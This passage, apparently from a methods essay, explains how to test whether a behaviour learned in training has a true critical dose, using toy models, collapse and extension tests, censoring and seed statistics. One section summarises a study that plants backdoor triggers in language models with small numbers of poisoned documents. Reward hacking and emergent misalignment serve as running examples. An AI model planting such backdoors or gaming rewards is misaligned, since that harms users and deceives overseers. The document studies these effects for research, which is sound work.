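Curves that coincide on this clock favour a finite-time crossover, but they do not rule out a critical dose far below the doses tested. If d_c were 0.01 instead of 0.2, model B would give 0.96 for both of the first two runs, and no realistic experiment could tell that from model A. The team should compare the curves while the behaviour is still spreading, because the curves will coincide whatever the mechanism once every run is close to 1.

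A failed collapse is harder to interpret because it can occur without a critical dose. The last column has no critical dose, yet over the first two rows it fails the test even more badly than model B. This kind of growth could occur if a behaviour needs two dosed examples in the same batch to reinforce each other.

It is tempting to go further and estimate d_c by finding the offset that makes the curves collapse. In model B, the log-odds rise by 6 in the first run and by 4 in the second. Since the rise is proportional to (d − d_c)·T,

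(0.8 − d_c) · 1,000 / ((0.4 − d_c) · 2,000) = 6/4

which gives d_c = 0.2, the correct value. But the same calculation on the last column, where the rises are 6.4 and 3.2, gives a critical dose of 0.27 that does not exist. Two runs can always be made to fit. The remedy is to add a run below the estimated critical dose. At a dose of 0.2, the fitted version of model B predicts that the behaviour will shrink from 1 per cent to 0.04 per cent, whereas in the d² variant it grows to 5 per cent.

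### Counting poisoned documents

The clearest published example of curves that coincide on the dosed-example clock comes from data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, intended to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

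The larger models trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The threshold was therefore about the same number of documents at every size, though as a share of the data it would differ by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models. The attack also took hold after similar numbers of poisoned documents during training.

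The larger models saw more clean text, so their size might have compensated for the greater dilution of the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the result held. In something closer to a dose sweep, they then resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Runs that had reached the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share.

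Model A's steep rise with the number of dosed examples would produce the gap between 100 and 250 documents even without a critical dose.

The number of poisoned examples is not an exact clock, however. When they made up a large part of a batch, the Pythia model had to be trained on more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of successive updates on poisoned data also matters, and a denser batch spreads the same examples over fewer updates. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate of 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90 as the learning-rate multiplier fell from 16 to 1. Multiplying the count by the learning rate does not remove the difference, since 20 × 16 is 320 and 90 × 1 is 90.

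Clean examples can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. There may therefore be a share of poison so small that clean data weakens the backdoor faster than the poison strengthens it, which is the kind of balance d_c describes in model B. For the gibberish attack, that share would have to be below the 0.00016 per cent that was enough to poison the largest model.

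### When training itself collapses

The learning rate is hard to use as a dose because it also sets the speed of training. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They use "collapse" to mean that a model that has been improving suddenly loses most of its reward, not that curves overlap.

In asynchronous training, one group of processors generates answers while another updates the model. This saves time, but the answers come from an older copy of the model, which the system refreshes every S updates. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with three values of S and four constant learning rates, η. The two models gave identical results. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed.

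| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product S·η. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less survived, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The time to collapse depends only on the learning rate η. The cumulative learning rate at collapse (η times the collapse time) was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every failed run, so halving η doubles the time to collapse unless it prevents the collapse.

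The threshold for S = 32 falls as runs get longer, but further runs suggest that it eventually stops moving. Stopping every run after 100 updates would place it between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, and stopping after 200 would place it between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. That drop alone looks like a pure crossover. However, Song and colleagues also trained the 3B model at four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ for about 1,400 updates, more than twice the time at which the 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ rule would predict collapse, and none of these runs collapsed. On the cumulative-learning-rate clock, the failed runs collapse at about the same point and the surviving runs continue past it, as one would expect on the two sides of a genuine boundary.

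Song and colleagues also repeated these four runs with three random seeds, but for only 500 updates. The rule predicts collapse after about 533 updates at 6 × 10⁻⁸ and about 640 at 5 × 10⁻⁸. They acknowledge that the repeated runs end before then and show only that the seeds agree. The evidence for long-term stability at those two rates therefore comes from one long run each.

The match between the failed runs is also less precise than it looks, because the team dates each collapse to a refresh of the answer-generating copy, so every time in the table is a multiple of S. With S = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the first refresh is at update 32, and a run that failed any time before then would get the same entry. Allowing for this rounding, Song and colleagues calculate that a common failure point anywhere between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ would fit all the Llama results. A third model,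 Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, also followed the inverse relation but failed at 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the clock must be recalibrated for each training setup.

Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory based on how far the weights have moved from the initial model. Above the boundary, errors from outdated answers keep pushing the weights in one direction. The optimiser limits the size of each update in proportion to the learning rate η, so the distance grows steadily with cumulative learning rate until the model leaves the region where training works. Below the boundary, the updates mostly cancel out, and the theory guarantees that the model stays in that region for a time proportional to 1/η², but not indefinitely. Nobody has yet checked the theory against measured distances, and a run that continues past the time set by the collapse clock could still fail through some slower process.

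### Schedules tied to the length of the run

Song and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, but many teams lower it during training, often to zero at the planned end. The state of a run at step 1,000 then depends on how long the run was planned to last. If the rate falls linearly from η₀ to zero, a run planned for 1,000 steps finishes with a cumulative learning rate of 500η₀. A run planned for 2,000 steps has already accumulated 750η₀ by step 1,000, and its learning rate is still half its initial value. An intermediate checkpoint from the longer run therefore can't replace the final checkpoint of the shorter one in a comparison.

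A decaying learning rate also gives early examples more weight than late ones. When Souly and colleagues used a linear decay, poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were much less effective than at a constant learning rate. If growth is proportional to both the dose d and the learning rate η, the right clock is the sum of η·d over all updates. Their results at different learning rates suggest that this proportionality is only approximate, so a constant learning rate is safer for a collapse test.

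In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compare runs by the fraction of training completed, x, and also use x to set the learning rate. They trained networks of different sizes, including transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, on generated images and chess games. For each size, they estimated the training length that makes the best use of compute. They plotted loss against x after subtracting L₀, their estimate of the loss that no amount of training could remove, and dividing the result by its value at the end of the run.

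The curves for all sizes coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero, they differed by less, over much of the later part of training, than repeated runs of a single model did before this rescaling. Qiu and colleagues derive the overlap for a constant learning rate from a standard formula for the loss after t tokens in a model with p parameters:

L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

At the compute-optimal length t\*, the two shrinking terms stay in a fixed ratio, (t\*)^(−μ) = r·p^(−ν), with r = ν/μ. The rescaled loss at fraction x is then

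(r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and the model size has dropped out. The overlap is easy to break. In the chess experiment, it disappeared when the researchers let training length grow with model size to the power 1.2 instead of 1.02. In a simpler type of network, using the same learning rate at every size also broke it, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. Whole curves can thus reveal differences that the end points hide, which is a good reason to compare dose runs throughout training.

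But a dose sweep should not copy the rescaling, because dividing each curve by its own final value makes every curve end at 1, whether or not the original final values agree. In the collapse test, model B's runs at doses of 0.8 and 0.4 end with hacking rates of 0.80 and 0.36. Rescaling would turn both into 1 and erase the difference the test is meant to detect.

### Loss and distance as clocks

A model that has learned more from harmful data may behave worse, regardless of how many steps it took. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow harmful data sets, such as risky financial advice, and plotted misbehaviour on unrelated questions against training loss. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly as a logarithmic function of the loss.

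They also looked for exceptions, meaning pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better behaviour. To do this, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the financial data with several learning-rate schedules, including some in which the rate rises and falls repeatedly. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they evaluated the models on more samples, as expected if it was largely sampling noise. So in this experiment, the schedule seems to affect behaviour mainly by changing how much the model learns from the harmful data. Loss is not always a usable clock, though. In some of their runs it fell quickly and then levelled off, after which it could no longer be used to tell a short run from a long one.

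The main objection to clocks of this kind is that the dose affects the clock as well as the behaviour. Models A and B show how this can hide a critical dose. Suppose we measure distance from the initial model by the change in the log-odds of hacking. In both models, a run hacks in 80 per cent of its responses when its distance reaches 6, whatever its dose. In model B, a run reaches that distance in 1,000 steps at a dose of 0.8, 3,000 at 0.4 and 12,000 at 0.25, but never at 0.2 or less. Plotted against distance, the curves of the runs that reach 6 coincide exactly. The critical dose shows up only in the runs that never get that far, and the comparison leaves those out.

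Matching on loss can hide an effect in the same way. If a higher dose makes a model hack more by helping it learn the hack better, then comparing runs that have learned the hack equally well removes most of the dose's effect. The comparison then only tests whether the dose also changes behaviour by some other route. A team that wants to know whether a dose is safe should match runs on a clock it sets in advance, and report any runs that never reach a given loss or distance.

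In a run with a dose of 1 per cent, almost all of the training loss comes from clean examples, so it is a poor measure of what the model has learned from the dosed ones. The loss on a fixed, held-out set of dosed examples can be compared between doses.

Loss is more useful for measuring delay. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed text about an unwanted subject from the training data, then estimated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to match the filtered model's loss on that subject. The filtered models' loss fell more slowly as compute increased, so the ratio between the two amounts of compute grew with scale. Had the ratio stayed constant, filtering would only have slowed learning by a fixed factor, and a single conversion factor would have aligned the two sets of curves.

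## Whether the threshold stays put when training is extended

The most direct test for a critical dose is to train for longer and measure how the threshold changes. An experimenter measures the midpoint dose d\*(T) at several training horizons T, each longer than the last by the same factor, and estimates the limit that d\*(T) approaches as T grows. If the limit is zero, the steep curve was a finite-time crossover, but if it is clearly above zero, the limit is an estimate of the critical dose, d_c.

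The midpoint falls by the same amounts in models A and B, by 0.345 between 1,000 and 4,000 steps and by 0.086 between 4,000 and 16,000. Only model B has a critical dose, at 0.2, so the size of these drops can't show whether a model has one. The experimenter has to work out the value at which the midpoint will settle as training continues.

A simple curve to fit is

d\*(T) = d_∞ + C · T^(−a)

where d_∞ is the limit, and C and a describe the approach to it. With midpoints d₁, d₂ and d₃ at three horizons spaced by a factor b, the solution is

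(d₁ − d₂)/(d₂ − d₃) = b^a and d_∞ = d₃ − (d₂ − d₃)/(b^a − 1)

In both models the ratio of the drops is 4, so a = 1 and the midpoint will fall by another 0.086/3 = 0.029 after step 16,000. At that step it is 0.229 in model B and 0.029 in model A, so its limit is 0.2 in model B and zero in model A.

Measured midpoints have errors, so the estimated limit needs a confidence interval. If a is known from theory to be 1, two horizons a factor of 4 apart are enough, and independent errors of 0.02 in each midpoint produce an error of about 0.027 in the limit. An error that size is small enough to distinguish a critical dose of 0.2 from zero, but not one of 0.03. If a has to be estimated as well, the curve will always fit three horizons perfectly, so a fourth is needed to check it.

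If each horizon is 4 times the last, three separate sweeps take 21 times as much compute as the shortest alone. At a constant learning rate, the experimenter can read all the horizons from one set of long runs, although the midpoints then share the same random errors. If the learning rate decays, each horizon needs its own runs. The range of doses must also shift with the midpoint. In model A, almost every run in a sweep with no dose below 0.1 would show the behaviour at 16,000 steps, so the sweep could not locate a midpoint.

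### Slowing down near the critical dose

The midpoint moves even in a genuine transition because runs take longer to settle near the critical dose, d_c. *Finite-time scaling in local bifurcations* (2018) gives the settling time at dose d for two common cases. It grows as 1/|d − d_c| when two states exchange stability, and as 1/√|d − d_c| when a stable and an unstable state merge and disappear.

Corral (2024), in *Universal finite-time scaling in the transcritical, saddle-node, and pitchfork discrete and continuous bifurcations*, derives the shape of the whole curve for continuous transitions. For the earlier example, dx/dt = (d − d_c)x − x², the outcome after a long run is approximately

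x(T) ≈ G(y)/T, with y = (d − d_c)T and G(y) = y·e^y/(e^y − 1)

The function G is smooth. It approaches 0 well below the critical dose d_c, equals 1 at d_c and approaches y well above it. A measured curve therefore bends gently through d_c, where the outcome is 1/T. It develops a sharp corner only as T goes to infinity, so a rounded curve is not evidence against a genuine transition.

The formula does not include the starting value. Plotting T·x against (d − d_c)T should make the curves from all horizons coincide, and Corral confirmed this in simulations of several simple systems. The law applies only to long runs close to the critical dose.

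However, a midpoint is a poor marker for a continuous transition. The long-run outcome keeps rising with dose, so the halfway level depends on the highest dose in the sweep. If the doses in this example extend to d_c + 1, the long-run midpoint is d_c + 0.5. Fitting the whole curve works better, as does tracking the dose at which the behaviour first rises above its floor.

### A bottleneck and a barrier

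Two further mechanisms make the midpoint move at very different speeds. One has a critical dose and the other does not.

Suppose that a model normally settles at a low, stable level of hacking, and that this stable state disappears at a critical dose. Such a dose is called a *fold*. Just above it, nothing holds the model in place, but the push towards more hacking is still weak around the old state, so the run lingers there. Close to the fold, the dynamics take the form

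dx/dt = m + x²

where x is the distance from the old state and m = c(d − d_c) for some constant c. When m is negative, there is a stable state at −√|m| and an unstable one at +√|m|. They merge at m = 0, and above that there are none. The time needed to pass through the bottleneck is the integral of dx/(m + x²) over all x, which is π/√m. Setting this equal to the horizon gives

d\*(T) = d_c + π²/(cT²)

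Training four times as long cuts the remaining distance to d_c by a factor of sixteen, compared with a factor of four in model B. *Finite-time scaling on low-dimensional map bifurcations* (2025) extends finite-time scaling to discontinuous transitions of this type.

Now suppose that the clean state is stable at every dose, but that random fluctuations in training occasionally carry a run over a barrier into hacking. Some accounts of grokking describe it as an escape of this kind. Let the chance of escape per step be

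k = k₀ · e^(−B/d)

where k₀ is the rate of attempts and B is the height of the barrier. After T steps, a share e^(−kT) of the runs is still clean. Half have escaped when kT = ln 2, so

d\*(T) = B / ln(k₀T/ln 2)

Every run would eventually escape, so there is no critical dose. But the midpoint falls only with the logarithm of training time. With k₀ = 0.1, doubling a run of 10,000 steps lowers the midpoint by 9 per cent, and making the run sixteen times as long lowers the midpoint by 28 per cent. Halving the midpoint would take about 1,400 times as much training, so an experimenter could easily mistake this slow decline for a fixed threshold with a little noise.

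The table compares the four laws. The constants for the bottleneck and the barrier are chosen to give similar starting values.

| Law | First horizon (steps) | Midpoint there | At 4 times the horizon | At 16 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 0.460 | 0.115 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 0.660 | 0.315 | 0.229 | 0.2 |
| Bottleneck | 1,000 | 0.660 | 0.229 | 0.202 | 0.2 |
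| Barrier | 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.145 | 0 |

The curve fit described above can fail under the barrier law. The fit passes exactly through the law's three midpoints but gives a limit of 0.084, a critical dose that does not exist.

A better check is to plot 1/d\* against the logarithm of T. Under the barrier law the plot is a straight line, so 1/d\* rises by the same increment each time T quadruples, here 0.95. If there is a critical dose, the increments shrink towards zero. In model B they are 1.66 and then 1.20, while in model A they grow. The check needs precise measurements, because 5 per cent errors in the barrier midpoints would produce errors of 0.4 to 0.5 in each increment.

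The barrier law does hold in language models, at least when they generate text. Farid studied GPT-2 and Pythia models stuck in repetition loops. The dose was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Escape from the loops followed the barrier law, and the barrier was the gap between the repeated token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. The temperature needed to leave a loop fell roughly as 1/ln N, where N is the length of the generated text.

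### A critical step size that falls during training

A threshold can be perfectly sharp at every moment of training and still have no positive limit. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, show this in a model that can be solved exactly. A linear student network starts with random weights W and learns to copy a teacher with weights W\*. Each update moves it part of the way:

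W_new = (1 − ε)W + εW\*

The quantity being varied is the learning rate, ε, also called the step size. At first, the student's random starting weights give its weight covariance matrix a continuous band of eigenvalues. What the student has learned becomes visible when one eigenvalue separates from this band. For infinitely large matrices, the separation happens at an exact learning rate, so it is a phase transition in the strict sense.

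Training shrinks the random band and strengthens the signal, so the critical step size falls. Rearranging the formula that Park and colleagues give for the time of the transition, the critical value after t updates is

ε_c(t) = 1 − (1 + ρ^(1/4) · σ_W)^(−1/t)

where ρ is the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions and σ_W sets the spread of the starting weights. With ρ = 0.5 and σ_W = 1, it is 0.457 after one update, 0.141 after four and 0.037 after sixteen. In the long run it falls as 1/t, like the midpoint in model A. Every step size between 0 and 1 eventually produces the transition, however small it is.

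The same model also has a boundary that stays at ε = 2 throughout training. Each update multiplies the student's error by 1 − ε, so the error grows without limit when ε is greater than 2. Both boundaries are sharp in a diagram of step sizes after a single update, and it takes further training to see that one is temporary. In Park and colleagues' simulations of networks with two common non-linear activation functions, the region in which the signal is visible also spread to smaller step sizes over 75 updates.

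### Memorised biographies

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough extension test so far, which concerns memorised facts. The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed these with educational web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch. The dose is the *mixing ratio*, r, the share of training tokens that come from the biographies. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence about a person and accepting only the exact fact as an answer. Random guessing scores about 0.4 per cent.

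In the main sweep, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mix. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

In models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached about 80 per cent at 0.4. The change also appeared in the validation loss, so exact-match scoring did not cause it. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and when models learned to calculate the slope of a line.

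They then tested whether the low-ratio models just needed more training. At a ratio of 0.2, they extended training sixteenfold for the 70M model, to 512 billion tokens, and fourfold for the 410M model. Accuracy stayed near zero in both. By the end, the 70M model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, whereas at a ratio of 0.4, about 400 repetitions had been enough to reach 40 per cent accuracy.

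Another of their comparisons amounts to a collapse test on the dosed-example clock. They trained 70M models at ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for 64, 32 and 16 billion tokens, so each model saw the biographies the same number of times. Accuracy was 0.5, 40 and 87 per cent respectively. If only total exposure mattered, as in model A, the three results would have been about the same.

#### How much the extension rules out

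Extending a run is informative only if it continues past the point at which the behaviour would be expected to appear if there were no critical dose. Finding that point requires a law for how training time depends on the dose. Gu and colleagues measured how long the 70M model took to reach a given accuracy at ratios r from 0.2 to 0.8. The time was proportional to 1/r above 0.4 but grew much faster as r fell below that. For an accuracy of 40 per cent, they fitted a power law and an exponential to the results at higher ratios.

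The 70M model at a ratio of 0.4 reached 40 per cent after about 32 billion tokens. Scaling each law from that run gives a prediction for a ratio of 0.2:

| Law for training time | Tokens predicted for 40% accuracy at r = 0.2 | Does the 512-billion-token run rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 64 billion | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Proportional to r^(−3.84) | About 460 billion | Yes, narrowly |
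| Proportional to e^(1.51/r) | About 1,400 billion | No |

The exponential law is the barrier law written as a time instead of a midpoint, and it has no critical ratio. It predicts that training sixteen times as long would lower the ratio needed for 40 per cent accuracy from 0.4 to about 0.23. The run at 0.2 would still have been below the threshold, so its failure is consistent with a threshold that moves slowly.

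The threshold moved. At a ratio of 0.3, accuracy was only 7 per cent after 32 billion tokens, but with more training the model reached the 40 per cent needed for the fits. The threshold in the main sweep therefore depends partly on the training horizon, regardless of what happens at lower ratios.

Gu and colleagues argue that the training time grows faster than exponentially. They report that the model at a ratio of 0.25 needed more than twice the training that the exponential fit predicts. This would favour a genuine transition, since the training time rises faster than any exponential in 1/r near a critical ratio. But the published figures are hard to reconcile, because the fit, scaled from the run at 0.4, predicts about 310 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.25, and twice that is far more than the 256 billion at which the researchers stopped these runs. A barrier that rises more steeply than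 1/r could also produce faster-than-exponential growth without a critical ratio.

#### Why a model might ignore the biographies

A theory of how models use limited memory gives a stronger reason to expect a critical ratio. Gu and colleagues assume that a fully trained model stores at most M bits and uses them to minimize its overall loss. Let p be the frequency of each fact in the biographies. Using one more bit for biographies lowers the overall loss by r·p. Using it for web text lowers the loss by (1 − r)·v(M), where v(M) is the benefit of one more bit for predicting web text. This benefit falls as M grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first.

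The biographies are worth storing only if

r · p > (1 − r) · v(M)

Below that ratio, the best model stores none of them, even if it has room for them all. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as M^(−α), then v(M) is proportional to M^(−α−1), and for small ratios the critical value is

r_c ∝ 1 / (p · M^(α+1))

Training time does not appear in this formula, so the theory predicts a critical dose in the sense used here.

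To test the theory, the researchers trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared with very different frequencies. The minimum frequency at which a model learned a biography fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.15. The theory, using their measured value of α, predicts 1.28.

The theory also implies that a model may learn more facts from a smaller set, because each biography then appears more often. At a ratio of 0.2, the 410M model scored 1.2 per cent with 800,000 biographies but 39.8 per cent with 720,000. Each biography appeared only 10 per cent less often in the larger set, which under model A would have lowered accuracy from 39.8 to about 29 per cent. The much larger drop is good evidence that accuracy depends steeply on frequency, but these runs all had the same length, so they do not show that the threshold is permanent.

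The theory describes the best possible model of a given capacity. It does not include the optimiser, which might take far longer than 512 billion tokens to reach that solution, or might settle on a different one. Together, the collapse test, the extension and the theory make a critical ratio more likely than a simple delay, but the threshold might still keep falling very slowly. Training a 70M model at a ratio of 0.25 for several times 310 billion tokens would test that better than the run at 0.2.

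### A dose effect that faded

Extending an experiment can also weaken an apparent effect of dose. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) gives an example from text generation, with no training involved. Kaplanski repeatedly fed the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini back to it as input, inserted some text at one step, and measured whether the insertion redirected the loop. The dose was the number of inserted tokens, and the horizon was the number of steps.

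One outcome was whether the loop stayed in the cluster of similar texts it had entered right after the insertion. When the loop kept its full history, the rate of staying was 51 per cent for insertions of 1,500 tokens, 32 per cent for 2,000 and 41 per cent for 3,000. This dip suggested that very large insertions behave differently from moderate ones. Inserting one text repeatedly instead of several different ones produced almost the same pattern, so the dip was not due to the particular texts used.

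Kaplanski then ran the loops for another 50 steps, keeping the cluster definitions fixed. The dip shrank from 14.3 percentage points at step 29 to 3.9 at step 79. The 95 per cent interval at step 79 includes zero but also a dip of up to 15.8 points, so the effect may not have vanished. A simpler measure, the share of loops that had left their original cluster, stayed high throughout. Repeating the experiment at the same length had confirmed the dip, and only the longer run suggested that it was mostly temporary.

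### Runs that end before the event

Many runs in an extension test end before the behaviour appears. Statisticians call these runs *censored*. They give only a lower limit on the onset time, because the behaviour would have started after the last step, if at all.

Leaving these runs out makes the behaviour look faster than it is. Suppose an experimenter trains ten models for 1,000 steps, and four begin to hack, at steps 300, 500, 700 and 900. The average of the four is 600 steps. If the chance of starting, k, is the same at every step, a run that starts at step t contributes k·e^(−kt) to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. A run that reaches step 1,000 without hacking contributes e^(−1,000k), the probability of seeing nothing. The likelihood is highest when

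k = (number of onsets) / (total steps before onset or the end of the run)

The four runs that hacked contribute 2,400 steps to the total and the others contribute 6,000, so k = 4/8,400 and the average wait is 2,100 steps.

The bias is worst at low doses, where most runs are censored and only the fastest remain. Onset times at these doses therefore look too short, so waiting time seems to rise less steeply as the dose falls, which can hide a critical dose. Recording a censored run's last step as its onset time causes the same problem.

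In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026), an independent researcher, checked these methods on real runs by measuring how long small transformers took to acquire new capabilities. To estimate the median waiting time, he treated every censored run as infinitely long, which gives a valid median as long as at least half of the runs show the capability. He then repeated all three groups that contained censored runs, with twice the training. In each group, the earlier estimate exactly matched the median from the longer runs, whereas the median of only the runs that had shown the capability had been 15 to 19 per cent too low.

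To include censored runs in a test for a critical dose, the experimenter replaces the constant k with a rate that depends on dose. Two possible versions are k = s·d and k = s·(d − d_c), with the second rate set to zero below d_c. The experimenter fits each version to all the runs, including those in which nothing happened. A rate that stays constant during a run suits sudden random escapes. In models A and B, the behaviour grows gradually and onset times cluster around a typical value, so the fit needs a different distribution. That fit still includes each censored run, using the probability of seeing nothing by the end of the run.

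Even with a careful fit, a capability's absence from a few runs cannot prove that it needs a minimum concentration of certain data. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text and found such a minimum for one capability, which appeared in 10 out of 10 runs above it and 0 out of 12 below. In Dong's fitted law, the capability's rate of appearance is exactly zero below the minimum. But if the capability appeared at a constant rate in the 12 runs below the minimum, with an average wait of four times the run length, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of not seeing it in any of them. Ruling out slower rates would take more runs or much longer ones.

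The usual methods also assume that the reason a run ended is unrelated to how soon the behaviour would have appeared. Gu and colleagues stopped some runs when the loss on general text rose too far, including one at a ratio of 0.2 that ended after 20 billion of its planned 32 billion tokens. If the runs that deteriorate fastest would also have learned the biographies soonest, treating them as ordinary censored runs makes learning look slower than it is.

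Long training can change what a model is able to learn. Dong trained models on plain text before introducing the repeated passages, and the longer he waited, the longer the capability took to appear. Past a certain point, it did not appear before the runs ended, although the validation loss had fallen smoothly. Adding dosed data to a model that has already trained for a long time may therefore produce a threshold caused by the delay. In an extension test, the dose should be present from the first step and stay constant.

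## Why the result needs fresh seeds

The clock and extension tests compare runs at different doses and lengths, but two runs with the same dose and length can also end differently if their random *seeds* differ. A seed is a number that fixes the starting values of any new weights, the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model samples. With only one run at each dose, an experimenter can't tell how much of a jump comes from the dose rather than the seeds.

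Seeds matter most near the threshold. Suppose that in model A the initial hacking rate varies between 0.5 and 2 per cent of responses from seed to seed. After 1,000 steps with a dose of 0.1, runs hack in 1 to 5 per cent of responses, and with a dose of 1 they hack in more than 99 per cent. At the midpoint dose of 0.46, the hacking rate ranges from 33 to 67 per cent.

Real runs show the same pattern. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) studied grokking in small networks and repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The time to generalise typically varied by 8 per cent between seeds, but by 18 per cent at a setting near the boundary of the region where networks generalised before training ended. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that, in experiments that train a model to agree with its own most common answer, repeating a run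 with a single fresh seed moved some thresholds by one step of the dose grid.

### How a search exaggerates a threshold

Researchers often start with a coarse sweep, see a jump, and add doses around it. They may also choose the cutoff and run length that show the jump most clearly. These choices are fitted to what the first seeds happened to do, so those seeds are no longer independent evidence for the threshold.

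With few seeds, chance alone can look decisive. Suppose the behaviour appears in three runs out of three at some dose. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is the true rate p at which three successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5 per cent:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29

The behaviour might therefore appear in as few as 29 per cent of runs at that dose. If it appeared in ten out of ten runs, the lower limit would rise to 69 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a team testing a dose that looks safe would need 36 runs without the behaviour to bring the upper limit below 10 per cent.

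Searching over doses makes misleading results more likely. Suppose ten doses each have a true success rate of one half, so the dose has no effect. The chance that at least one dose succeeds on all three seeds is still 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74 per cent. There is also a 13 per cent chance that a dose with no successes sits directly below one with three, which would look like a perfect threshold.

Resampling the data does not make up for having too few seeds. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the existing results, and *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out that three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples. An estimated effect can also shrink as seeds are added. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an AI agent's own memory store, one effect fell from 0.115 with three seeds to 0.021 with 44. The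 study estimates that establishing an effect that small would take about 1,900 seeds.

### Fixing the test before running it

*Confirmatory seeds* are random seeds that a team first runs after it has fixed the hypothesis, the doses and the analysis. The test excludes the seeds that suggested the threshold.

| Decision | How a later choice could create or sharpen a threshold |
|---|---|
| Doses, and where the threshold should lie | The team counts any jump as the one it expected |
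| Horizon and clock | It stops when the doses are furthest apart |
| Outcome and success cutoff | It places the cutoff in a chance gap between runs |
| Number of seeds, or a rule for adding more | It stops as soon as the results agree |
| Which runs to exclude | It drops awkward runs on one side of the threshold |
| Treatment of censored runs | It counts them as failures at some doses and omits them at others |
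| Hardware and numerical settings | It reruns a seed elsewhere and keeps the result that fits |

A team can run most of its new seeds at one dose below the claimed threshold and one above it instead of repeating the whole sweep.

Looking at the results early is acceptable if the plan allows for it and the team reports it. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of reusing training batches, registered its analysis and a rule for the number of seeds. The team first looked at the results after three seeds, then increased the number to eight under that rule. The study discloses this look and another made when 106 of the 144 runs were complete. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also calls for researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried.

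A stricter method is to keep some runs unseen. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that language models keep or lose during pretraining, set aside three seeds before training. The researchers trained models on these seeds but did not evaluate or plot the results, so that they could later use them to test registered predictions. They had reason to be careful, since 12 of their other registered predictions had failed and 22 had held.

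### Grokking at 12,000 parameters

Experiments on a model small enough to retrain hundreds of times show how misleading results from a few seeds can be. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on arithmetic written as text, such as "7+5=", where the answer is the last digit of the result. A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on held-out problems reached 70 per cent.

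In one task, the model had to give the last digit of (a + b)(c + d), and the dose was the share of all possible problems that appeared in the training data. A pilot with three seeds per dose suggested a clean threshold, with no successes at 20 per cent and three at 40 per cent. With ten seeds per dose, three runs succeeded at 20 per cent and nine at 30 per cent. If the true success rate at 20 per cent is 0.3, three seeds will all fail about one time in three.

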